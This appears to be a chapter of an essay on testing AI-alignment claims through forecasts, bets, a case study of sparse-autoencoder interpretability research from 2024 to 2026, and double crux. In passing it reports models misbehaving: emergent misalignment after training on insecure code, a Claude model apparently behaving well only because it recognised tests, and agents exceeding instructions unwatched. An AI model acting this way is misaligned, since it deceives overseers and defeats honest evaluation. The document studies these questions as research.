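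The June milestone seems not to have been met. That month, Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* suggested that in 2027 systems might manage tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend held. The speed-ups are harder for outsiders to check because the companies hold most of the relevant data.

Greenblatt also had a rule for what to do if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline he had built for Anthropic. He would move his own forecast for powerful AI earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its forecast later.

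### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

The olympiad forecasts came out of a longer attempt by Christiano and Yudkowsky to find something to bet on. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through rapid but fairly smooth growth, while Yudkowsky expected a much sharper break. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and listed test scores, investment, company valuations and self-driving cars. He argued that if Yudkowsky's view explained the past better, it should also predict something different about the next few years.

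Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extrapolating current trends. He expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end. If so, the two theories implied almost the same probabilities for most things anyone could observe before then, and betting on those things would not have shown which theory was right. Christiano accepted that this was possible, but said that in that case Yudkowsky couldn't later claim that events had gone as he had predicted.

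Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet on one question. Christiano would have been surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky leaned the other way, but he thought chatbots might already have passed $1 billion in China, and he worried that self-driving cars could reach $10 billion through some trivial niche. Neither had looked into the numbers, and Yudkowsky said they were still only drawing pictures of the future.

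The olympiad forecast was easier to pin down because a public definition already existed. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at 4%. He then went through ten years of past papers, found that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold more often than he had remembered, and raised his estimate to 8%. He kept his estimate for an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky, which staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, while Christiano gave no gold medal only about 1.1 times the probability that Yudkowsky did, so Yudkowsky had much more credibility to gain from being right.

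Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, the consistency check from the previous section implies that four years without one should have lowered the 25% only to about 24%. He thought they could learn little from the olympiad about their deeper disagreements, such as whether progress is smooth in areas where many people already work.

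In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level results at the International Math Olympiad. The olympiad certified Google DeepMind's result, while OpenAI evaluated its own, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). In a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI said it had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). Christiano confirmed that the question should resolve yes.

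Yudkowsky's forecast was the more accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.71 against 0.85, but both would have done better by guessing 50%. One event is also a poor measure of anyone's judgement. The medal may not have shown much about AI either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. One participant in the discussion admitted to losing track of what the original disagreement was about. Since the bet concerned the pace of progress, it did not resolve their disagreements about alignment.

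### Guessing a result before publication

Alignment researchers can also forecast experiments that somebody has already run but not yet published. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment". After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of real and invented experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its mentions of Hitler.

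Asking people to rate how surprising a result would be before they learn of it is an easy way to prevent them from saying afterwards that it was obvious. But a rating of "very surprising" might mean a probability of 10% or 0.1%, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. The survey also doesn't show which alignment claims the respondents held. The result should have reduced confidence in the claim that RLHF makes a model's good behaviour robust, because a little training on bad code undid much of that behaviour, but it gave little reason to retract the weaker claim that ordinary chatbots mostly do what users intend. The team could have asked each respondent to state their claim about RLHF next to their rating.

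According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge and the scoring thresholds. Two models can also have nearly the same overall rate but misbehave in quite different ways. A forecaster who predicts that "fewer than 10% of answers will be misaligned" therefore needs resolution criteria that specify the judge, the threshold and which kinds of misbehaviour count.

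### Betting on a catastrophe

A bet gives a proponent a financial reason not to overstate a claim. Someone who tells an audience that RLHF will certainly scale may think harder when a critic offers a bet at ten to one. A refusal proves little, though, since many people dislike gambling or don't want to commit money for years. The stake also has to matter to the person, and the risk of losing $1,000 won't restrain an executive whose company earns billions from such optimism.

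A pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction can't collect, so the doubter has to pay first. The pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

What such a bet reveals depends on the interest rate. Suppose a doubter pays $1,000 now and the pessimist must repay $2,000 in ten years if no catastrophe has happened. At 4% interest, $1,000 would have grown to about $1,480 anyway. The pessimist breaks even when

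P(survival) × $2,000 = $1,480

so P(survival) is 74%, and the deal is attractive only to someone who thinks a catastrophe is more than 26% likely. If the repayment is $1,500, anyone above about 1% should accept, so accepting says very little. A pessimist might also take the money because they need a loan, and the doubter has to trust them to repay it.

Even a repaid bet may be weak evidence about alignment, because the world could survive until 2030 either because alignment turned out to be easy or because nobody built a dangerous system by then. Both sides would learn more from betting on an earlier event, but only if they disagree about it. Yudkowsky and Christiano considered a bet on whether the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano thought this much more likely than Yudkowsky did. He pointed out that Yudkowsky could win only when the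 end already looked too close for four more years of growth, so Yudkowsky would have little time to benefit from winning.

### What a single probability leaves out

Many people refuse to give a probability because a single number hides how little they know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, develops this objection with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6. The three unseen sides could have one too, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance, which is hidden by the single estimate of 1/3 you might make from the visible sides.

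Lohn suggests splitting an expert's view of catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then C / (C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, or might mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, in which case the 25% rests on almost no evidence. Because a policymaker would want to know which the expert means, Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

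These are good questions, and they justify asking for more than a probability, but proponents should still give one. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities. He concedes that his own measures also try to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them. His measures are also harder to score. An expert who gives a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997 has given an answer compatible with almost any outcome, so a proponent could use such an answer to avoid choosing between two versions of a claim.

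Probabilities can also express ignorance, if people say how much new evidence would change them. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads. One knows the coin is fair after tossing it thousands of times, while the other has never seen it and considers every possible bias equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the first still says about 50%, but the second says about 92%. A proponent of an alignment claim who feels ignorant can therefore give 50% and add that one good experiment would change that estimate a lot.

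### Forecasts and the four questions

A forecast can rule out a version of a claim, provided the critic has chosen an event that separates the versions.

Stating a probability removes the ambiguity of a word like "promising", but the description of the event can still fit both versions of the claim. Anthropic's "we expect" didn't specify a probability, and "powerful AI" was ambiguous until Greenblatt listed what it would have to do. Yudkowsky and Christiano even interpreted "by 2025" differently.

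The main weakness of Greenblatt's exercise is that he chose the list of abilities, the 50% figure and the markers himself. He asked Anthropic to correct him if he had misread it. Until Anthropic accepts his choices, it can say that it meant something less demanding or less likely. Yudkowsky and Christiano chose their own probabilities, but Christiano wrote nearly all of the resolution criterion, and noted that Yudkowsky had never corrected it.

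Forecasts leave the best dated record of the techniques so far. For example, Christiano publicly moved from 4% to 8% within days, before any new progress in AI. He later said the change had nothing to do with forecasting AI. He had looked up how hard the problems were.

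## A case followed from 2024 to 2026: claims for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The history of claims about SAEs illustrates several of the techniques. A critic made forecasts about SAEs, traders bet on them, and researchers who had invested heavily in them ran tests that SAEs could fail.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

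Each layer of a language model represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to identify the model's concepts from these numbers, but most of the individual numbers respond to a mix of unrelated things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this happens because mixing concepts together lets a model learn more of them than it has neurons.

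An SAE is a second network that tries to separate them again. It converts the list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. In the standard design:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Vf + c

Training adjusts the numbers in W, V, b and c, and ReLU replaces any negative entry with zero. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

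(squared difference between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f is called a feature. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have another AI system do so. Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also increase a feature's activation. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

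Nothing in the formula rewards a feature for making sense to people, or for being useful. Both versions of the claim about SAEs therefore need evidence of their own:

- Modest: SAEs find features in a model that people can interpret.
- Ambitious: that is true, and those features help make models safer better than other methods do.

### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The paper came out on 21 May, and he graded it the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves the full list with his probabilities:

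| What the paper would include | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tuning a model through its SAE, with better results than standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
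| 5. A model running through its SAE loses harmful abilities that the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No |
| 6. Finding and removing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did contain | 25% | No |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8. Detecting unusual events, such as jailbreaks, by how badly the SAE rebuilds them | 15% | No |
| 9. Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
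| 10. Making edits that nobody chose by first looking at the features | 5% | No |

The two versions divide roughly between the third and fourth predictions. Casper expected the first three to come true because other researchers had already done similar things, and he said that none of them would show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. For several of the rest, he named a technique to compare SAEs against. For example, removing a harmful behaviour with an SAE would count as useful only if it was competitive with screening the training data.

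He then scored the paper. It earned 1 − p for each thing it included and −p for each thing it left out, where p was his probability. Each item therefore contributes the outcome (1 or 0) minus p, and the total is the number of successes minus the number he expected. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so the score is

3 − 3.74 = −0.74

This score measures how the paper did against Casper's expectations, not how accurate his forecasts were. His forecasts were excellent, with a Brier score of about 0.02, because everything he gave more than a 50% chance happened and nothing he gave a lower chance did. If Anthropic had also met the sixth prediction, the paper's score would have risen to +0.26, while his Brier score would have worsened to about 0.07. One commenter compared the paper to a profitable company whose shares fall because investors had hoped for more.

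The disappointment was also smaller than "−0.74" may suggest. The probabilities of the last seven items add up to 1, so Casper expected one practical success and saw none. If the seven were independent, the chance of no successes was about 33% by his estimates.

Another reason not to read much into the seven failures is that Casper was predicting which experiments Anthropic would publish. If Anthropic never tried to detect jailbreaks with an SAE, the absence of that result from the paper is only weak evidence that SAEs can't do it.

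### The charge of motte-and-bailey

Casper called the paper's experiments brilliant but thought the paper oversold them with "Motte and Bailey claims," such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." He was beginning to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability research was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work.

His example is ambiguous, but both readings fall within the modest version. It can mean that SAEs produce some interpretable features, which the paper showed, or that their features are interpretable in general, which would take more than a selection of good examples to establish. The sentence doesn't mention safety. The ambitious version came from Anthropic presenting the research as motivated by safety, and from how other people interpreted it.

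The worst case came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed in letters to the British parliament and to President Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casper thought Anthropic's publicity seemed to have contributed. A commenter, Cody Rushing, called this unfair. He pointed out that the paper admitted it was unclear whether its methods were getting at "the fundamental thing we care about", and that Chris Olah of Anthropic had said in that day's New York Times that many other challenges lay ahead. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, agreed with Rushing and accused the firm of telling governments "bald faced lies". Another commenter reported that two people connected with the letter to Biden had since admitted that the claim was false, and that one of them said he hadn't proofread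 the letter.

Casper accepted these points as "basically fair". He agreed that Olah's team was careful to say what remained to be done, but thought its more sweeping sentences still helped spread the misconception. His complaint is about careless wording and falls well short of showing the retreat and return that Shackel's definition requires.

Other comments dealt more directly with usefulness. Zack M. Davis asked why steering a model by its features did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had looked for features first and then shown what those features could do. He said a fairer test would start from a list of edits chosen by someone else and compare SAEs with the many existing ways of changing a model's behaviour. Aaron Scher pointed out that some texts plainly about dangerous AI activated the corresponding feature only weakly, so an alarm that relied on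 strong activation would miss them. Chris Leong defended Anthropic's priorities, arguing that outsiders could run many of the missing experiments but could not test whether the method scaled to a large commercial model.

Nobody in the discussion defended the claim that SAEs already beat other methods at making models safer. Rushing and Nanda defended Anthropic by pointing out how little it had claimed. But they were speaking for themselves, so their comments didn't commit Anthropic to the modest version of the claim.

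### Five tiers and a fragile second forecast

Later in 2024 Casper set out what better evidence would look like. He sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

1. **Pontification:** researchers look at their results and assert an interpretation.
2. **Basic science:** they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. **Streetlight or toy demonstrations:** they do a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or one picked because the method suits it.
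4. **Useful engineering:** they do a useful task competitively, or do one that no other method can.
5. **Net safety benefit:** the tool reduces risks by more than it helps to make AI systems more capable.

The modest version needs only the second tier, while the ambitious version needs the fourth and arguably the fifth. Casper put the Golden Gate Bridge model in the third tier. He thought research had not reached the fifth tier and had barely reached the fourth, through a 2023 study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to strong players.

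He made a second forecast about eight accomplishments that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI might contain. This time every item required SAEs, or a similar method, to be competitive with other techniques in a fair comparison. His probabilities for the eight items added up to 1.65.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that "next paper" was a fragile criterion. If his colleagues got a good result on any one of the eight items, they would probably write a paper about that item alone. They might also publish basic science on SAEs, or negative results. The outcome would depend heavily on how a team divided its work into papers, which has nothing to do with how useful SAEs are. Shah recommended asking whether each item would happen by a certain date.

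Under Casper's scoring rule, a paper that did one of the eight things superbly and nothing else would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, almost as low as the paper that had disappointed him in May. Casper defended his total but granted that Shah had a point, and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well.

The Manifold question, which Zvi Mowshowitz created after Casper's first forecast, did have a date. It was whether people would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved no in June 2025. But Anthropic had already accomplished three, so a "no" could mean anything from no further progress to four more successes. Traders had at one point put the chance of success at only 16%, so they learned little from the result. A question about whether anybody would accomplish even one of the remaining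 seven would have been more informative.

Nanda asked a better question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which was whether somebody would use SAEs or a similar method to beat the baselines on a practical task in the next year. When Casper wrote about it, forecasters put the probability at 63%. Casper, the best-known critic of SAE research, found this surprisingly low and said he would bet on yes. He had also guessed correctly that Nanda's team was already working on such tasks.

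### Google DeepMind runs the test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published the results. They had reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make it possible to do something that was difficult without them. So they looked for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

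They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request contains an unfamiliar jailbreak, a piece of text meant to trick the model into complying. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

Smith and colleagues expected that a probe limited to a few SAE features would work better on new jailbreaks. An ordinary probe can pick up any accidental pattern in its training data, whereas a few meaningful features should capture what matters. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts with one set of jailbreaks and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

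Given one harmful and one harmless prompt picked at random from the new set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes using five or more features came close to perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team tried to be fair to SAEs. It suspected that its SAEs had seen too few real conversations, so it trained them further on chat data, which helped but did not close the gap. But another part of the procedure favoured the linear probe. While inspecting the SAE features, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar accidental patterns from the data, which probably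 spared the linear probe some mistakes.

Simpler methods competed with SAEs even here. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with other probes across many datasets. SAEs at first seemed good at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but the researchers got similar results without them. They noted that the earlier promising results each came from a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly "initially tricked" by gains that disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline. They add that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their result more credible, but it is not fully independent of the DeepMind result because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

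Google DeepMind's team then moved away from basic research on SAEs. It no longer expected them to be a "game changer", but still thought they were useful for exploring mysterious behaviour in models. The harmful-intent test alone would not have persuaded the team, but other groups had also reported poor results when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge, and the few clear successes came from rather contrived tasks. The researchers thought good uses for SAEs would be easier to find if they were such a big step forward.

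### What did the test count against?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had built a widely admired application of SAEs, did not think the experiment tested the claims it was supposed to test. A member of the DeepMind team had listed three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find things nobody was looking for, represent concepts crisply, and break a model's activity down completely. The team member thought the experiment provided evidence about the second and third. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalised better to new data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false no matter how good SAEs were.

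The authors partly agreed. They wrote that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the SAE should not have a feature for it. Or the concept may be there and the SAE failed to learn it. If they had first described what an ideal SAE would do on this task and why, they might have found the weak step in their reasoning before running the experiment.

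But Marks's objection defends only the claim that SAEs describe a model well. The result still matters for the claim that SAEs are better than other methods at making models safer, because a method that takes less compute did better on an important safety task, whatever the reason. The DeepMind researcher likewise argued that it counts against SAEs if linear probes work on a task like this and SAEs don't.

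Marks argued that when a method that involves no interpretability beats an SAE, people should usually lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, not only of SAEs. In his own example, he and his colleagues had trained a classifier to guess people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession was correlated with gender. They then used SAE features to stop the classifier from relying on gender, without any examples that separated the two. Casper had praised this study as the sort of research that could improve the field. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and that his method might fail on a harder one. He still thought interpretability was most promising where nobody can collect data that separates the behaviour they want from the behaviour they don't.

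The exchange also revealed which version of the claim Marks held. He had always treated SAEs as a fancy way of sorting activations into groups, and he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate kind should be useful already. He conceded that many others had hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything in a model accurately enough to rule out hidden dangers. He also conceded that they probably did have "a big update to make". A year earlier, in the comments on Casper's post, Ryan Greenblatt had warned that this plan would need much better technology.

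### A goal for 2027

A month after the DeepMind results, Amodei announced a larger goal. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the finished tool to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks.

This sentence concerns interpretability in general, so Anthropic could achieve the goal without SAEs. Of the six parts of a success criterion, it includes a property and a loose date, since "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. It has "reliably" and "most" instead of a threshold, and it has no baseline. The missing baseline matters most, given what had happened to SAEs. Amodei described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others had to find it, some of them using interpretability tools. Marks later listed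 the same exercise as one of the cases where a simpler method, searching the training data by meaning, had done well.

Amodei also said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, so missing the 2027 goal would not contradict his forecast. He acknowledged a remaining gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value", so he wasn't claiming that anyone had established the ambitious version yet.

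Nanda replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Some people argue that a deceptive AI could fake its behaviour but not its thoughts, so only interpretability can catch it. Nanda thought this argument held behavioural tests to a standard of rigour that interpretability could not meet either. Interpretability tools would make errors even if models never tried to hide anything. He did not expect either approach to give "highly reliable" protection against superintelligence, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still thought interpretability was worth having as one imperfect safeguard among several.

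He said that he used to believe the view he was attacking. He also added a correction, explaining that he had set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, but found on rereading Amodei's essay that it did not explicitly say so. He kept his argument, changed the framing and apologised. Even a careful, expert critic had attributed a more ambitious claim to Amodei than Amodei had stated. Asking Amodei first which version he would defend could have prevented the mistake.

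### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By late 2025 the field was arguing about its goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

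SAEs were the team's main cautionary example. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features. Looking back, it couldn't say what a somewhat smaller error showed about how useful SAEs were, and it thought it had learned far more from the practical tests. It now defends a position between the modest and ambitious versions, which is that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal, but that a researcher who already knows what to study does better to build a dataset for the purpose.

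The document's best example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic and did not depend on SAEs. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it could tell it was being tested. Researchers found the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising a test and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, SAEs did no better than this simple steering. Nanda (2025) used the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for trying simple methods first.

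Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants researchers to pursue a full understanding of how networks work, because a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao uses "ambitious" to describe this goal of full understanding, whereas the "ambitious version" of the SAE claim is about usefulness for safety, which the *pragmatic* camp wants to measure.

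Gao proposed some demanding tests. In one, researchers would write explanations of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and check whether the model still performs as well. He admitted that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he could think of, but he reported progress on weaker ones. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, which are sizeable components of a model. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, although it had to train new models designed to be easy to understand.

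A commenter on Gao's essay followed Naess's advice and went through the possible meanings of "full understanding". If it means that some person can answer any question about the system, it is impossible, because no person can hold that much detail. Plenty of time wouldn't help, because they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would invalidate the answer. If it means only that their answers would be much more robust than those from pragmatic methods, it may be achievable, but the commenter couldn't see why anyone would still call it ambitious. Gao had himself written that full understanding might not be possible. He was recommending research that would be very valuable if it succeeded, which people can reasonably pursue without believing that it probably will.

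*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays, argued that each camp was right about something and missed something. Neither camp's case still depended on SAEs.

### New evidence in 2026

The newest results also put the modest version of the claim back in question. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. Their SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

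This suggests that a feature may make sense to people without being one of the parts the data was made from, but it doesn't refute the claim that people can interpret SAE features. "SAEs find interpretable features" can therefore mean either that people can sensibly label what an SAE produces or, more strongly, that those labels describe concepts the model uses. Looking at examples supports only the weaker reading.

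SAEs did much better on a different artificial benchmark, which contains about 16,000 known features and includes difficulties that its designers knew would trouble SAEs. The best SAE they tested scored 0.88 on a measure that combines the share of a feature's appearances that the SAE catches with the share of its detections that are correct. A linear classifier trained on the right answers scored 0.97. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude then experimented with SAE designs until one also reached 0.97. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different data and measures, but they show how much conclusions about SAEs can depend on the artificial data. The improved design still needs to be tested on a real model, because Claude could run many quick experiments against this one benchmark and may have fitted the design to its quirks.

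Researchers also keep finding uses for SAEs. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* uses them to predict, before a model is fine-tuned, how the training will affect its performance in other subjects, which is a practical task but not a safety task. *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap about interpretability methods, mentions a 2026 paper whose title claims that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering. If that result holds up, it would reverse one of the findings that had discouraged Google DeepMind. A note in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls SAEs "a valuable tool", which believers in either version could accept.

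### What made anyone choose a version

Casper's first forecast did not make Anthropic choose which version of its claim to defend, because he had written the ten items himself and Anthropic never accepted them as a standard. When its paper missed seven of them, Anthropic had no claim to withdraw, and its defenders could truthfully reply that it had never claimed to have solved the problem.

Researchers at Google DeepMind changed their position most clearly, after running their own tests. They had chosen the task and the baseline, and had expected SAEs to win, so they could not say that a critic had misunderstood them or set an unfair standard. They later wrote that without such tasks they would have struggled to reach their conclusion with any confidence. They also had less to lose than a company defending a product. Giving up on SAEs meant abandoning a line of research they had worked on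 for a year or more, but they could apply their skills to other problems.

Still, the critics probably influenced which tests the DeepMind team ran. Casper had insisted on practical tasks and strong baselines before the team published any, repeating an argument that others had been making for years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks him by name among the people who made its points earlier and influenced its authors, but it doesn't mention his −0.74.

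## Double crux and joint searches for deciding questions

Casper's forecasts about SAEs did not commit Anthropic to anything, because he chose the questions himself. A critic can avoid this problem by looking for the question together with the proponent, and double crux is a method for doing this. A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. The method is named after what it looks for, a crux that both sides of a disagreement share.

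### How the exercise works

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches double crux in roughly these steps:

1. Find a disagreement and state it.
2. Make it concrete, so that both people know what they would observe if the statement were true.
3. Have each person list their own cruxes, then compare the lists and look for a shared one.
4. Imagine that somebody has settled the shared crux, first one way and then the other, and check that each person really would change their mind.
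5. Treat the crux as the new disagreement and repeat, until you reach something you can look up or test.

In an ordinary argument, each side guesses what the other's view rests on and attacks that, while the other side has a reason to hide its weak points. In double crux, each person describes what their own view rests on, which they know much better than the other person does. Finding a shared crux is progress even before anyone settles it, because both people then agree on what the answer depends on.

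One CFAR instructor recalled an argument about open borders in which one person, to the other's astonishment, believed that abolishing limits on immigration to the United States would hardly change how many people came. The number mattered to both of them, so they settled the question by making a rough estimate from available statistics.

### Looking for the crux about RLHF

Suppose a proponent says that RLHF aligns AI systems and a critic denies it. They soon find that they both accept a modest version of the claim, so they write down that they disagree about the ambitious version, which is that RLHF alone will keep AI systems safe even when those systems are more capable than people. If the proponent had believed only the modest version, the exercise would have ended here because they would have had nothing left to disagree about.

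The proponent's first crux is that raters' approval will remain a good guide to correctness after the raters can no longer check the answers. If the approved answers they can't check turned out to be mostly wrong, the proponent would give up the ambitious version. The critic expects them to be mostly wrong, but would remain unconvinced even if nearly all of them were correct, because such a system might misuse its access. The belief about raters is therefore a crux for the proponent only, so the two have not yet found a double crux.

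The critic's own crux is that agents trained with RLHF will exceed their instructions on long tasks that nobody watches. The proponent would also give up the ambitious version of the claim if agents often did this. The critic says that good behaviour on unwatched tasks and correct answers to the hard problems would be enough to accept that version. They now have a double crux in two parts. When they imagine both parts settled, the critic may also worry that a capable system could recognise the test and behave well only for that reason. They would then discuss whether researchers can disguise such a test.

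The answers also show which version of the claim a proponent holds:

| Suppose it turned out that | Someone who believes the ambitious version | Someone who believes modest-only |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots trained with RLHF mostly ignore what users ask | Gives up both versions | Gives up the modest version |
| Raters mostly approve wrong answers to problems they cannot check | Gives up the ambitious version | Has nothing to give up |
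| Agents often exceed their instructions when nobody watches | Gives up the ambitious version | Has nothing to give up, if the claim was about chatbots |

Nobody has to run a test to get this information. If a proponent says that neither of the last two results would matter, they are either defending a claim about chatbots or have some other reason for believing the ambitious version, and the questioner can ask for that reason.

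Comparing probabilities can expose a false crux. If a person would abandon a claim whenever the crux was false, the claim can be true only if the crux is, so they can't consistently be more confident in the claim than in the crux. If a proponent puts 60% on the ambitious version and 50% on raters' approval remaining a good guide, either one of the numbers is wrong or the belief about raters was only a strong consideration rather than a crux.

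### Do most beliefs have a crux?

The main objection to double crux is that people usually believe things for many reasons, none of which is decisive. One critic made this argument on an online forum, citing the many independent lines of evidence for evolution and the many philosophical arguments about God, each with its own objections and replies. If one person's belief rarely depends on a single consideration, two people's beliefs will even more rarely depend on the same one.

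Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist about alignment starts at even odds and has ten independent reasons for pessimism, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together they bring the odds to about 58 to one, or 98%. Dropping any one reason still leaves the odds at about 38 to one, or 97%. None of the ten is a crux, so a critic who insists on finding one will probably get an invented answer.

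CFAR instructors replied that in practice they found cruxes much more often than this reasoning suggests. One of them used an example to explain how that could happen. People have many reasons to think that a falling object near them accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of those reasons would stop mattering if they learned that they were on the Moon. Similarly, two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree because they differ on one background assumption that determines whether the evidence applies.

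This seems right about some disputes over alignment. An optimist might cite ten encouraging experiments on chatbots, each time assuming that more capable systems will behave as chatbots do. That shared assumption is a crux, though no single experiment is. The pessimist's ten reasons would also have a crux if they all relied on one assumption about training. So whether a belief has a crux depends on how independent its supports are, which people often learn only by looking. If they find no crux, they can do as the critic of the technique recommended and exchange their strongest considerations, beginning with those where new evidence would change their confidence most.

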